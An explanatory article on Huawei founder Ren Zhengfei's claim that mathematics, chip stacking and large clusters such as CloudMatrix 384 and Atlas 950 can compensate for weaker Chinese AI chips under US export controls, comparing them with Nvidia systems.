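# Ren Zhengfei's claim that mathematics, stacking and clusters can make up for weaker Chinese AI chips

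## What Ren Zhengfei claimed in June 2025

Ren Zhengfei is the founder and chief executive of Huawei, a Shenzhen company that makes telecommunications networks, smartphones and Ascend AI chips. On 10 June 2025 People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, printed an interview with him on its front page. Ren said that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones. He said Huawei made up for this by using mathematics and methods other than shrinking transistors, and by joining many chips into clusters. Later in the interview he said there was no need to worry about chips. If he is right, American export controls make China spend more money and use more electricity but do not stop it from building AI as capable as anyone's. Otherwise, the controls will hold China back more as AI needs more computing.

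Ren made the remark when asked about an American warning. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach them. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025), an annotated translation of the interview, cites a press report that one Chinese data center firm promptly halted a small order of Huawei chips. Executives at the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent worried that buying the chips would draw American scrutiny.

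Lim (2025) reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design* that the interview came out on the second day of trade talks between American and Chinese officials in London, and that the US commerce secretary's presence there suggested some export restrictions might be open to bargaining. People's Daily said only that the conversation took place "recently", so the newspaper chose which day to print it.

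### What the controls withhold

A chip begins as a die, a single piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic. For decades the main way to make chips faster was to make transistors smaller. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, mainly because they shrink. Each generation of manufacturing is called a process node and named in nanometres (7 nm, 3 nm). Smaller numbers mean denser transistors. Making the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory placed beside the computing die to supply data fast enough to keep it working.

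By June 2025 the controls covered all of this. The US cut Huawei off from advanced American components in 2019, and rules from 2020 stopped foreign foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, from making chips to Huawei's designs. Since 2022, as Lim noted, US rules have barred Chinese companies in general from buying the most advanced chips and the equipment and software for making them. ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in December 2024 the US restricted sales of HBM as well.

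A company with weaker chips can try to catch up by building clusters with more chips and better connections between them, because no single chip, American or Chinese, trains a large AI model. The model does not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among thousands. Each chip computes its share and must then exchange partial results with others before the next step can start. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so the cluster's output depends on its network as well as its chips.

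### Three phrases with one verb

The Chinese text puts the three methods in a single sentence. People's Daily's *The More Open a Country Is, the More It Will Drive Our Progress* (2025) gives that text beside an English version. Global Times' *The more open the country, the more it will drive our progress* (2025) gives the official English.

| Ren's words | Literal translation | Global Times' English |
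|---|---|---|
| 用数学补物理 | use mathematics to supplement physics | "use mathematics to compensate for physics" |
| 非摩尔补摩尔 | non-Moore supplements Moore | "non-Moore's Law approaches to complement Moore's Law" |
| 用群计算补单芯片 | use group computing to supplement the single chip | "group computing to make up for single-chip limitations" |

All three phrases use the verb 补, which Global Times translated with three different English verbs. It is the everyday word for patching a jacket or filling a gap. It can mean making up all of a shortfall or only part of it, so the wording doesn't show how much of the deficit Ren thought Huawei had recovered.

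He also did not define the methods. "Mathematics" most naturally means algorithms that reach the same answer with fewer or less demanding operations. "Non-Moore" covers any gain that does not come from smaller transistors, such as putting several dies in one package. CGTN's *Huawei is bridging chip gap with science and patience, says CEO*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, named CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei machine that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, as an example of a cluster. Ren had not given this example himself.

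### A modest claim and a strong one

Ren made two different promises about these methods. He ended the sentence containing the three phrases by saying that the results can reach a practical condition (实用状况). In his next answer, just after remarking that China's opportunities lay in low-end and mid-range chips, he repeated the formula for silicon chips and said that it served "to meet our current needs". This is the modest claim that Huawei's chips are good enough for current work.

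Ren made the strong claim when the reporters asked about China's advantages in AI. He named its young people, power supply and communications network, then said of chips that "computational results can match the most advanced global standards" through "superposition and clustering", in Global Times' wording. Schneider, who translated the pair as "stacking and clustering", interjected to ask what had become of the earlier worry about backward chips. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) also noticed that the statements seem to conflict, but thought both could be true. Logically they can, because a machine with enough inferior parts may match a rival with better ones. Ren's claim would still hold if the Chinese cluster needed three times as many chips and a much larger electricity bill to get the same results.

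The Chinese word translated as "stacking" is 叠加, a general term for adding one thing on top of another, which physicists also use for the superposition of waves. Engineers who mean the vertical stacking of dies usually say 堆叠. Lim took Ren to mean packaging, with several chips bundled together for higher performance, which is possible. But Ren uses the word loosely. According to the Chinese minutes of a talk that November, *练秋湖畔贝壳图书馆漫谈* (2025), he applied it to civilizations that, added together, had created the new China. Beside "clustering", 叠加 may mean little more than adding more chips. The strong claim alone is therefore little evidence that Huawei had an advanced three-dimensional packaging technology.

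A third passage does not fit the strong claim well. Ren said that Huawei spends about 180 billion yuan (25 billion dollars) a year on research and development, and that about 60 billion of it goes to basic theory, with no performance targets. He argued that breakthroughs depend on theory and that without them "we will not be able to catch up with the US". If Huawei had already caught up in every way that matters for AI, it would have less catching up left to do. He probably meant something more cautious than the headlines suggested: clusters let Huawei match US computing for now, but matching the chips themselves depends on research that he says elsewhere takes ten or twenty years or longer.

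### Reasons to sound weak, and to sound strong

Schneider warned against taking the admission of weakness at face value. He argued that Huawei and the Chinese government have "every incentive to sandbag", or play down what Chinese chipmakers can do. In his view, they remember the foreign backlash against Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan, and want the Trump administration to believe that it concedes little by easing controls on the inputs to chipmaking or enforcing them laxly. In *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'* (2025), Tom's Hardware likewise asked whether the admission, on that front page, reflected what Beijing wanted.

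Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had the opposite motive. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Huawei a formidable competitor and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50%, though Schneider noted that data supporting this figure are hard to find. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips in China, and a strong Huawei helped his case. The month before the interview, he had told reporters that export controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025).

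Sandbagging explains only half of what Ren said, though, because he also claimed that Chinese computing matches the best in the world. Both claims suit the same negotiation, because Huawei is no threat if it is behind, and the controls achieve nothing if clusters close the gap. The claim to match the best also reassures readers in China. These motives don't make either statement false, but they mean that neither Ren's word nor Huang's is enough to establish how strong Huawei is.

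### Before and after the interview

The parts of the formula are older than the interview. In 2012 Ren told experts from Huawei's laboratories that physical methods of solving problems were nearing saturation and that mathematical ones deserved more attention. Tang (汤, 2019) quotes the remark in *华为 5G 与数学* ("Huawei 5G and Mathematics") and gives an example from mobile networks. Huawei's mathematicians in Russia found a way to remove interference between several carrier signals, which led to a single base station that could serve 2G, 3G and 4G phones. Mathematics did replace hardware in this case, but the obstacle was a signal-processing problem in radio.

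In May 2019, days after Washington put Huawei on its trade blacklist, Ren told Chinese journalists that throwing money at chips does not work and that a country has to throw in mathematicians, physicists and chemists. At the same session, recorded in Huawei's *采访实录 第三册* (2019), he gave reassurances about chips that proved badly wrong. He said that Huawei could make all its high-end chips itself if American supplies stopped. When a reporter asked whether Washington might next put pressure on TSMC, he replied that there was no need to worry much about something that had not happened. Washington did so a year later. Huawei's share of the smartphone market fell from a peak of 20% in the second quarter of 2020 to below 4% from early 2021, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Invest in China's *Huawei opens new chapter on profit surge*.

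After that loss, Huawei's rotating chairman Guo Ping said something close to the second and third phrases. In March 2022 he said that Huawei would use larger chip area and stacking to stay competitive with less advanced manufacturing, according to Gizchina's *Huawei confirms chip stacking technology for the first time*. He meant packaging, as Li's *Huawei explores IC product breakthroughs through advanced packaging and optimizing system architecture* reports that he spoke of connecting and stacking dies with different functions. Guo also said that a company without access to advanced processes must look for breakthroughs in the whole system. In February 2025, at a meeting between President Xi Jinping and entrepreneurs, Ren said that concerns about China's shortage of chips and operating systems had eased, according to The Standard's *Huawei founder dashes chip shortage fears*.

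Ren returned to the subject on 14 November 2025, in a talk to coaches and winners of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. A doctoral student from Princeton asked how Huawei would cope with long-term limits on its resources. Ren answered that there would be a surplus of computing power in the future. According to the English minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025), he listed the coming Ascend 950, 960 and 970 and wondered how many 970s anyone would need. He treated the supply of computing as a linear projection certain to come true and demand as the unknown, but gave no figures for either.

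Ren also tempered his June claim. He said Huawei was in many respects at least a generation behind the chips that other Chinese companies use, because the sanctions fell on Huawei while most of those companies could still buy American technology. Huawei had been forced into self-reliance, he said, and self-reliance was no match for globalization. In June he had said Huawei was one generation behind the United States. The new gap of "at least" one generation was measured against chips sold in China, and if he meant AI chips, export rules already kept those below the best American ones.

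Ren said a 22-year-old Russian engineer at Huawei had invented a remainder algorithm that might improve the multiply-accumulate units, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in an AI chip. Huawei had not adopted it, he said, because a chip it had designed was still not in production after six or seven years and the company could not switch to a new structure. So it may take years before hardware can use a good mathematical idea. Ren also called heat the biggest problem for chips, and stacked dies are harder to cool.

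His later statements are bolder. In July 2026 he endorsed the "tau law", a Huawei framework for improving chips without EUV machines, as the company's only technological path in semiconductors, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei founder endorses Tau Law as sole path for post-Moore chip development* (2026). *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reported that he called it crucial for survival. By November 2026 he was telling the New York Times that China would still overtake the United States in chips, according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026). The same article cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year.

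### The claim as an argument

Ren never set out his reasoning step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction from his remarks, with the premises that the strong claim seems to need.

1. The gap between single chips is small and does not grow.
2. Engineers can split AI work over many chips and lose little in the process.
3. Software and packaging add further gains.
4. China has enough chips, and enough electricity to run them.

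Ren asserted the first half of premise 1 but did not say in June whether the gap would stay at one generation. He also did not define a generation, which could mean a process node or a product cycle. Premises 2 and 3 restate the three phrases. He supported the electricity part of premise 4 by praising China's power generation and grid, but in June he gave no number for chips.

Ren's claim also assumes, though he did not say so, that Huawei's rivals gain less from the same methods. Nvidia's customers build clusters and write better software too, and any improvement available to both sides leaves the gap between them unchanged.

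A little arithmetic shows how the premises hang together. Suppose that a rival's chip is *r* times as fast as Huawei's. Let *e* be the efficiency of Huawei's cluster divided by that of the rival's, and *g* the gain Huawei gets from software and packaging divided by the rival's gain. To match each rival chip, Huawei then needs

*r* / (*e* × *g*)

chips of its own. With invented values of *r* = 3, *e* = 0.9 and *g* = 1.2, the answer is about 2.8. If the rival adopts the same software and packaging, *g* falls to 1 and the answer rises to 3.3. If instead the rival's chips double in speed while Huawei's stand still, it is 5.6, and it doubles again with every further doubling.

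The modest claim requires much less. Huawei needs only enough chips for the jobs its customers have today, whatever Nvidia's customers are doing. For the strong claim to hold, Huawei must make enough chips to keep up with the best American systems, and export controls make this harder. Without foreign foundries, EUV machines and imported HBM, each Huawei chip is weaker, so Huawei needs more of them, but the same shortages limit how many it can make.

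## Clusters in place of stronger single chips

The rated computing power of a group of chips is the sum of their ratings. For example, 384 chips rated at 0.78 PFLOPS each (one PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second) total about 300 PFLOPS, even if they are not connected. Their useful work adds up in the same way only if they receive each other's results quickly enough.

Suppose that in each step of a job, a group of chips spends 100 milliseconds on arithmetic and 10 milliseconds waiting for data. Doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 50 milliseconds, but if the wait stays at 10, the cluster is only 1.8 times as fast. With ten times as many chips, it is 5.5 times as fast, and each chip spends half its time waiting. Engineers can hide some of the waiting by giving chips a second batch of work while data for the first is in transit, but a larger cluster also puts more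 traffic on the network.

Huawei needs several chips to match one of Nvidia's best, so it runs into this problem sooner. It addresses the problem with the supernode, a group of chips connected by a network fast enough for software to treat them almost as one machine.

### Inside CloudMatrix 384

CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 general-purpose processors. Engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers, describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 48 nodes has eight Ascend chips, four processors and seven switch chips. Twelve racks hold the nodes, and four more hold a second tier of switches.

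The second tier consists of seven separate sub-networks, one for each switch chip in a node. Each sub-network has 16 switch chips, and each chip's 48 ports lead to 48 different nodes. The number of ports therefore sets the machine's size at 48 nodes of eight chips each, or 384 chips. A node's links to the second tier can carry everything its chips can send. This makes the network non-blocking, meaning all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. According to Zuo and colleagues, bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node, and the added delay is under one microsecond. Programmers therefore hardly need to consider which node a piece of work runs on.

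The racks stand too far apart for copper cables to carry such fast signals, so Huawei used optical fibre. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted 6,912 transceivers (devices that turn electrical signals into light and back), or 18 for every Ascend chip. The firm's report, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), describes a network without any copper cable, whereas Epoch AI says that Huawei uses copper inside each rack and optics between racks. Either way, thousands of optical parts draw power and sometimes fail. If one transceiver in a hundred failed each year (an invented rate), the machine would lose a link about every five days.

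### The trade against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

The usual comparison is with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces SemiAnalysis's comparison. The compute figures below are for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
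|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| PFLOPS per chip | 0.78 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| PFLOPS in total | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per rated TFLOPS | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |

Huawei's machine has 5.3 times as many chips, each with about a third of the performance, so its total performance is 1.7 times as high. It draws 3.9 times the power, so each operation uses about 2.3 times the energy. These figures come from an early version of SemiAnalysis's analysis. The firm's current page gives 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the energy per operation.

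The headline that Huawei "beats" Nvidia depends on comparing 16 Huawei racks with one Nvidia rack. Two NVL72 racks would supply 360 PFLOPS using 290 kilowatts, which is more computing power than CloudMatrix 384 supplies, for about half the electricity. In the formula for the strong claim, *r* is 3.2 here, meaning that Huawei needs 3.2 chips to match each Blackwell before any network losses or software gains.

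However, two Nvidia racks are not equivalent to one large supernode. In the newer GB300 version of the rack, according to Epoch AI, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71 chips in its rack but only 100 to chips in other racks. An Ascend chip in CloudMatrix 384 can send about 400 gigabytes per second to any of the other 383. For a job that needs 200 chips in constant contact, Huawei has the better network. Patel and colleagues called the network arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and its American competitor AMD were selling, though they placed the chip a generation behind.

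They also think electricity matters little, because China is short of silicon, not power. They write that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the whole US grid has. Electricity prices support their view. Tom's Hardware cites $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that rate, running CloudMatrix 384 at full power for a year costs about $274,000, or some $700 per chip, excluding the building's cooling. Chinese companies also cannot legally buy the GB200, so its better efficiency is of no use to them. CloudMatrix 384's larger drawback is the amount of silicon it needs, since it uses about three chips to do the work of one.

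### One expert per die

Large clusters help most with work that divides into many pieces. The leading Chinese models divide well because they are mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. In each expert layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts.

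A chip that holds many experts has to read all their parameters from memory and work through them in turn. If engineers give each expert its own die, the experts run at the same time and each die reads far less. But in every layer that uses experts, the data for a token must travel to eight dies and the results must return before the next layer can begin. On a slow network, this wait would cancel out the time saved.

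Huawei's engineers generate text with R1 on 160 chips, which contain 320 dies. They place one expert on each of 256 dies and use 32 more for duplicate experts that even out the load. The last 32 hold copies of a shared expert that processes every token. Engineers call this 320-way expert parallelism.

DeepSeek does something similar without a supernode. It spreads R1 over 144 Nvidia H800s, a version of the 2022 H100 made for China, in eight-chip nodes joined by a conventional network. Huawei's network makes the exchange faster. With 256 participants, Zuo and colleagues measured 152 microseconds to send tokens to their experts, compared with 194 in published H800 results, and 149 to bring the answers back, compared with 360. Overlapping communication with arithmetic raised their generation speed by only 6% to 9%. SGLang's developers, who make an open-source program for running models, had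 reported a 35% gain from this technique on H100s. Zuo and colleagues attribute the difference to how little time their chips spent waiting for communication in the first place.

Their measurements also show that the bandwidth each die achieved while sending out tokens fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes per second as the number of participating dies rose from 8 to 256. The physical network was non-blocking throughout, so they blamed their software and called the decline a scalability bottleneck that they had yet to fix.

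### The DeepSeek-R1 serving test

For their main test, Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to generate answers. They converted the model to 8-bit integers to reduce computation. The table shows their results alongside published results for Nvidia chips, in tokens per second per chip. "Ideal" figures are projections that assume work is spread perfectly evenly across the experts.

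| System | Reading the prompt | Generating | Generating, per rated TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 (ideal 6,688) | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H800, DeepSeek's service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's benchmark | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 (ideal 7,417) | 2,172 | 1.10 |

Huawei's chips beat the H800s in DeepSeek's service, but this is the comparison most favorable to Huawei, because DeepSeek's figures are averages from an operating service, while Huawei's come from a benchmark with fixed-length prompts. In the two other Nvidia tests, each chip generated 12% to 20% more tokens than an Ascend, partly because those tests processed 128 requests at a time, compared with 96 on the Ascend. Speed also depends on how long users will wait for each token. Huawei's figure of 1,943 allows 50 milliseconds per token, and it fell to 538 when Zuo and colleagues lowered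 the limit to 15 milliseconds.

The paper's claim to the best efficiency rests on the last column, which divides speed by rated arithmetic. The column's figures imply ratings of about 1,500 TFLOPS for the Ascend and nearly 2,000 for the Nvidia chips at 8-bit precision. This measure favours the Ascend because generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and the 910C comes close to an H800 in bandwidth. Customers pay for tokens, and the Ascend produced them at roughly the same speed as Nvidia's 2022 generation.

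That is still a good result for a chip with a third of a Blackwell's rated speed, and it supports Ren's modest claim that Huawei's computing can meet current needs. It gives less support to his strong claim. Both companies behind the paper sell the service they tested, and they didn't compare it with the NVL72. They also tested serving, in which a user's request occupies part of one machine for a few seconds. Training a leading model requires many thousands of chips, far more than one CloudMatrix 384 contains, to work in sync for weeks, and the record of training on Ascend chips is mixed.

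### Beyond 384 chips

In September 2025 Huawei announced two larger supernodes, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 with 15,488. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, made Ren's argument company policy. According to Huawei, he said the goal was to meet China's long-term demand for computing by building supernodes from chips made on the process nodes available to China.

Huawei could not just add chips to the older network, because its two tiers of switches are full at 384 chips. Epoch AI describes the Atlas 950 as a hierarchy in which 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while distant ones communicate over links that many other chips may be using at the same time. Huawei advertises about one terabyte per second per chip, but this is the rate at which a chip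 can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

To judge the design, an outsider would need to know the bandwidth between distant pairs of chips and the bisection bandwidth, which is the amount of data that can cross between two halves of the machine at once. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither. It thinks the machine could perform competitively if software keeps the heaviest traffic local, as it might with mixture-of-experts models, but it found too little evidence from production work to assume that doing so makes up for the weaker chips.

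Xu's own comparison shows that the number of chips Huawei needs is rising quickly. He said that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's coming NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power, World Energy reported. At that ratio, it takes about 8.5 Ascends to match each Nvidia processor. But the 144 counts dies, and Nvidia puts two in each package, so it takes about 17 Ascends to match one packaged chip. The figure was 3.2 in the comparison of CloudMatrix 384 with the NVL72. The increase is approximate because the two comparisons use different numerical precisions, but Huawei clearly needs a much bigger cluster to stay ahead of a single Nvidia rack.

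In 2022, before Huawei sold a large optical machine, Nvidia announced one with 256 H100s and two tiers of switches, then dropped it. Patel and colleagues say that the transceivers and the second tier made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei brought a larger version to market, which is an engineering achievement. It had a stronger reason than Nvidia to accept the drawbacks, since Nvidia could get more from 72 chips in one rack.

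Nvidia is enlarging its own supernodes. Epoch AI lists a 576-chip system for 2028, with copper links inside the racks and optical links between them, and thinks the following generation could reach 1,152 chips. Huawei may still keep its lead in network size for years.

### From exhibition to customers

Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 in public on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The exhibit had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, an eighth of the stated maximum, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). Huawei rated it at one EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS) with 8-bit numbers. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reported that Huawei planned a display of the same size for an industry conference in October. In Epoch AI's description of the network, 1,024 chips make up exactly one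 pod. Neither display therefore put any load on the top layer of switches, where congestion between distant chips is most likely.

In July, Huawei counted more than 750 of its older 384-chip supernodes in commercial use, at customers including internet companies, telecoms operators, banks, hospitals and manufacturers, according to 李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*. By 17 September the company put the number at more than 1,000 and said that Ascend 950 supernodes had also entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all 1,000 are complete, they contain at least 384,000 chips. Those chips are spread over many separate machines and customers, so they do not form a cluster that anyone could use for a single training run.

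At the same event, Huawei presented a supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, rated at eight EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers. This matches the total planned for the full Atlas 950, which has twice as many chips. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Connect 2026* that Huawei intends the new supernode for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. Jin (2026) reported in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* that Huawei still offers the 15,488-chip version, which would fill 220 racks and about 2,200 square metres.

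The 4,096-chip machine uses near-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light right beside the chip instead of in a plug-in module at the edge of the board. Huawei said that 5,500 of the new units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, about as much as a CloudMatrix 384 consumes. It put the system's availability at 99.8%, or about 17 hours of downtime a year. If these figures hold up in use, Huawei will have reduced the power use and unreliability that contributed to the failure of Nvidia's optical machine. Huawei plans to release the first Ascend 960 chips in early 2027.

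Huawei's cloud business opened rental of its Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, two months after opening it to Chinese customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes.

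## Mathematics for physics, and stacking for smaller transistors

The "mathematics" in Ren's first phrase probably means algorithms that need fewer or less exact operations. Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1 depended on such an algorithm. DeepSeek released the model in 8-bit floating point (FP8), a number format that the Ascend 910C cannot process directly, so Huawei's engineers converted the model to 8-bit integers (INT8).

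### Rounding a model to whole numbers

Engineers call this quantization, which means storing and multiplying a model's numbers at lower precision to save computing and memory. Without it, Huawei would have had to run R1 with 16-bit numbers, which would have increased the memory needed for the model's parameters from 670 gigabytes to about 1,340 and cut the chips' rated arithmetic speed by about half.

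An INT8 number is a whole number between −128 and 127. Suppose a model has to multiply two weights (numbers it learned in training), 0.634 and −1.27, by the inputs 2.54 and −0.913 respectively, and add the products. The exact answer rounds to 2.770. With INT8, the calculation has four steps.

1. Scale: divide the largest weight by 127, which gives a step size of 0.01. Do the same for the inputs, which gives 0.02.
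2. Round: divide each number by its step size and round to the nearest whole number. The weights become 63 and −127, and the inputs 127 and −46.
3. Multiply: 63 × 127 + (−127) × (−46) = 13,843.
4. Restore: 13,843 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.769.

The answer is off by about 0.05%. But one extreme value can make the rounding much coarser. If the largest weight were 12.7, the step size would be 0.1, and 0.634 would be rounded to 0.6, an error of about 5%.

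Much of the mathematics therefore aims to limit the effect of extreme values. Zuo and colleagues used methods that required no retraining. They searched for the scales that kept each layer's output closest to the original, used linear transformations to spread outliers over many numbers, and gave each token's inputs their own scale. They kept the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the gates that choose experts, at 16 or 32 bits.

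They then compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own online service on 16 benchmarks covering English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. The INT8 model scored lower on 11 and higher on five. Its largest loss was 0.73 points, on a Chinese test of factual questions, and its largest gain was 2.1 points, on Chinese exam questions. Rounding should not improve a model, so the gains probably reflect chance or small differences in the test settings, and the losses are small enough to have the same causes. The benchmarks did not include long tasks in which a model acts over many steps and small errors might build up.

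In this case, mathematics made up for missing hardware, but only once. Nvidia's H100 has supported FP8 since 2022, and the Ascend 950 now does too.

Huawei makes a similar trade in its optical links. He Tingbo (2026), who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, describes the company's near-packaged optical module, Hi-ONE, in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*. Optical modules often contain a processor that cleans up the signal. Hi-ONE uses simpler analogue circuits, which saves power and money but lets more bits arrive wrong. She writes that the network protocol tolerates the errors but does not explain how. Protocols commonly add spare bits for repairing damaged data or send the data again.

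### Nvidia's customers can use the same algorithms

An algorithm that reduces computation on an Ascend chip usually does so on an Nvidia chip too. Such an algorithm leaves *g*, Huawei's relative gain from software and packaging in the formula for the strong claim, near 1.

Software gains on Nvidia's chips can be very large. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of two software set-ups on the same Nvidia GB300 rack, at about 35 tokens per second for each user. One produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228. That 4.8-to-1 difference is larger than the 3.2-to-1 gap between a Blackwell and an Ascend 910C. Defenders of Ren's claim can fairly cite this as proof that better software can match a severalfold improvement in hardware, but in this case Nvidia's customers got the benefit.

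Nvidia also has the better foundation for such work. Its CUDA software lets programmers control its chips and gives them ready-made routines for common calculations. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. AI companies run demanding work on CUDA and report what is slow, and Nvidia uses the reports to improve its software and its next chips. As long as CANN uses its hardware less well than CUDA does, *g* is below 1, and Huawei has to improve faster than Nvidia just to raise it.

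The best reply to the portability objection is that scarcity changes what engineers work on. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips has good reason to design its models around the Ascend and to tell Huawei what goes wrong. Epoch AI thinks this could start the same feedback cycle that helped Nvidia, and that Chinese laboratories may share more about their models with Huawei than secretive American ones would with a supplier. Unlike a better algorithm, improvements to CANN would also raise *g*, because they would be useless on an Nvidia chip.

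Huawei is trying to attract such users. It has released many CANN components as open source and connected them to PyTorch, a popular tool for building models. The Ascend 950 also has hardware for the style of execution that CUDA is based on, which should make programs written for Nvidia chips easier to adapt. Still, according to Epoch AI, Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

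### Training on Ascend

Training is harder for the software than serving. Rounding that does little harm in a finished model can stop a model from learning. If a weight can only move in steps of 0.01, a correction of 0.001 rounds to zero. Training software therefore has to keep some numbers at higher precision.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia. This counts heavily against the reply from scarcity, because DeepSeek is known for tuning software closely to its hardware and had Huawei's help. It does not show whether the chips, the network or CANN caused the failure.

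Huawei has done better with its own models. Its engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model is similar in design to DeepSeek-R1 and slightly larger, with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. Evidently the engineers who know the chips best can train a model of that size on them. For Ren's strong claim to hold, outside laboratories would also need to train models on these chips, at the scale of the largest American training runs.

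### More silicon in one package

Packaging is the main "non-Moore" method. Engineers can place dies side by side or stack them.

Side-by-side packaging is already standard. A single die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell joins two of nearly that size. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two of about 665 square millimetres, and its Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because larger dies are more likely to contain defects and SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, has a less mature process than TSMC.

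Huawei's plans depend heavily on packaging. It wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects denser transistors to contribute only about 20%. Most of the rest has to come from larger dies or more of them. Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, also plans to enlarge its packages, from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, so packaging can make Huawei's chips faster without bringing them closer to Nvidia's.

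### Delay as the target

Huawei (2026) announced a broader theory on 25 May 2026, when He Tingbo presented the tau scaling law at a conference in Shanghai. Tau (τ) is the engineer's symbol for a time constant, a measure of how long a system takes to respond. He Tingbo argues that smaller transistors were useful because they let signals arrive sooner, so designers should aim at delay itself. They can cut it in the transistor, in the wiring, in the layout of the chip or in the network between chips. Her rule for each new generation is

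τ(next) = τ(now) / α

where α is the yearly improvement. She puts it at about 1.3 for phones and up to 10 for AI.

This is more a design goal than a law. The paper does not specify how the delays at the four levels combine into one number, and α varies with the product, so hardly any measurement could prove the rule wrong. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, which is far less than a tenfold gain every year, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from bigger systems and better software. He Tingbo herself points out that the law does not account for energy use. A machine that was ten times as fast and used ten times the power would satisfy it.

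LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more vertically stacked layers of transistors, is the most concrete part of the theory. Between ticks of a chip's clock, signals must pass through chains of switches and wires. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can run. On a flat chip, some of the wires in this path have to run far across the die. LogicFolding puts part of the path on a second die and bonds the two dies, copper pad to copper pad, so that a signal can pass from one layer to the other.

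A shorter wire has less resistance and less capacitance, which is the charge needed to change its voltage. Delay depends on the product of the two, so a plain wire that is 30% shorter has about half the delay (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In practice, designers break up long wires with amplifiers called buffers, which make the delay roughly proportional to length but take up space and use power. If wires caused 40% of the delay on a critical path (an invented figure) and the wire delay fell by 30%, the clock could run about 14% faster.

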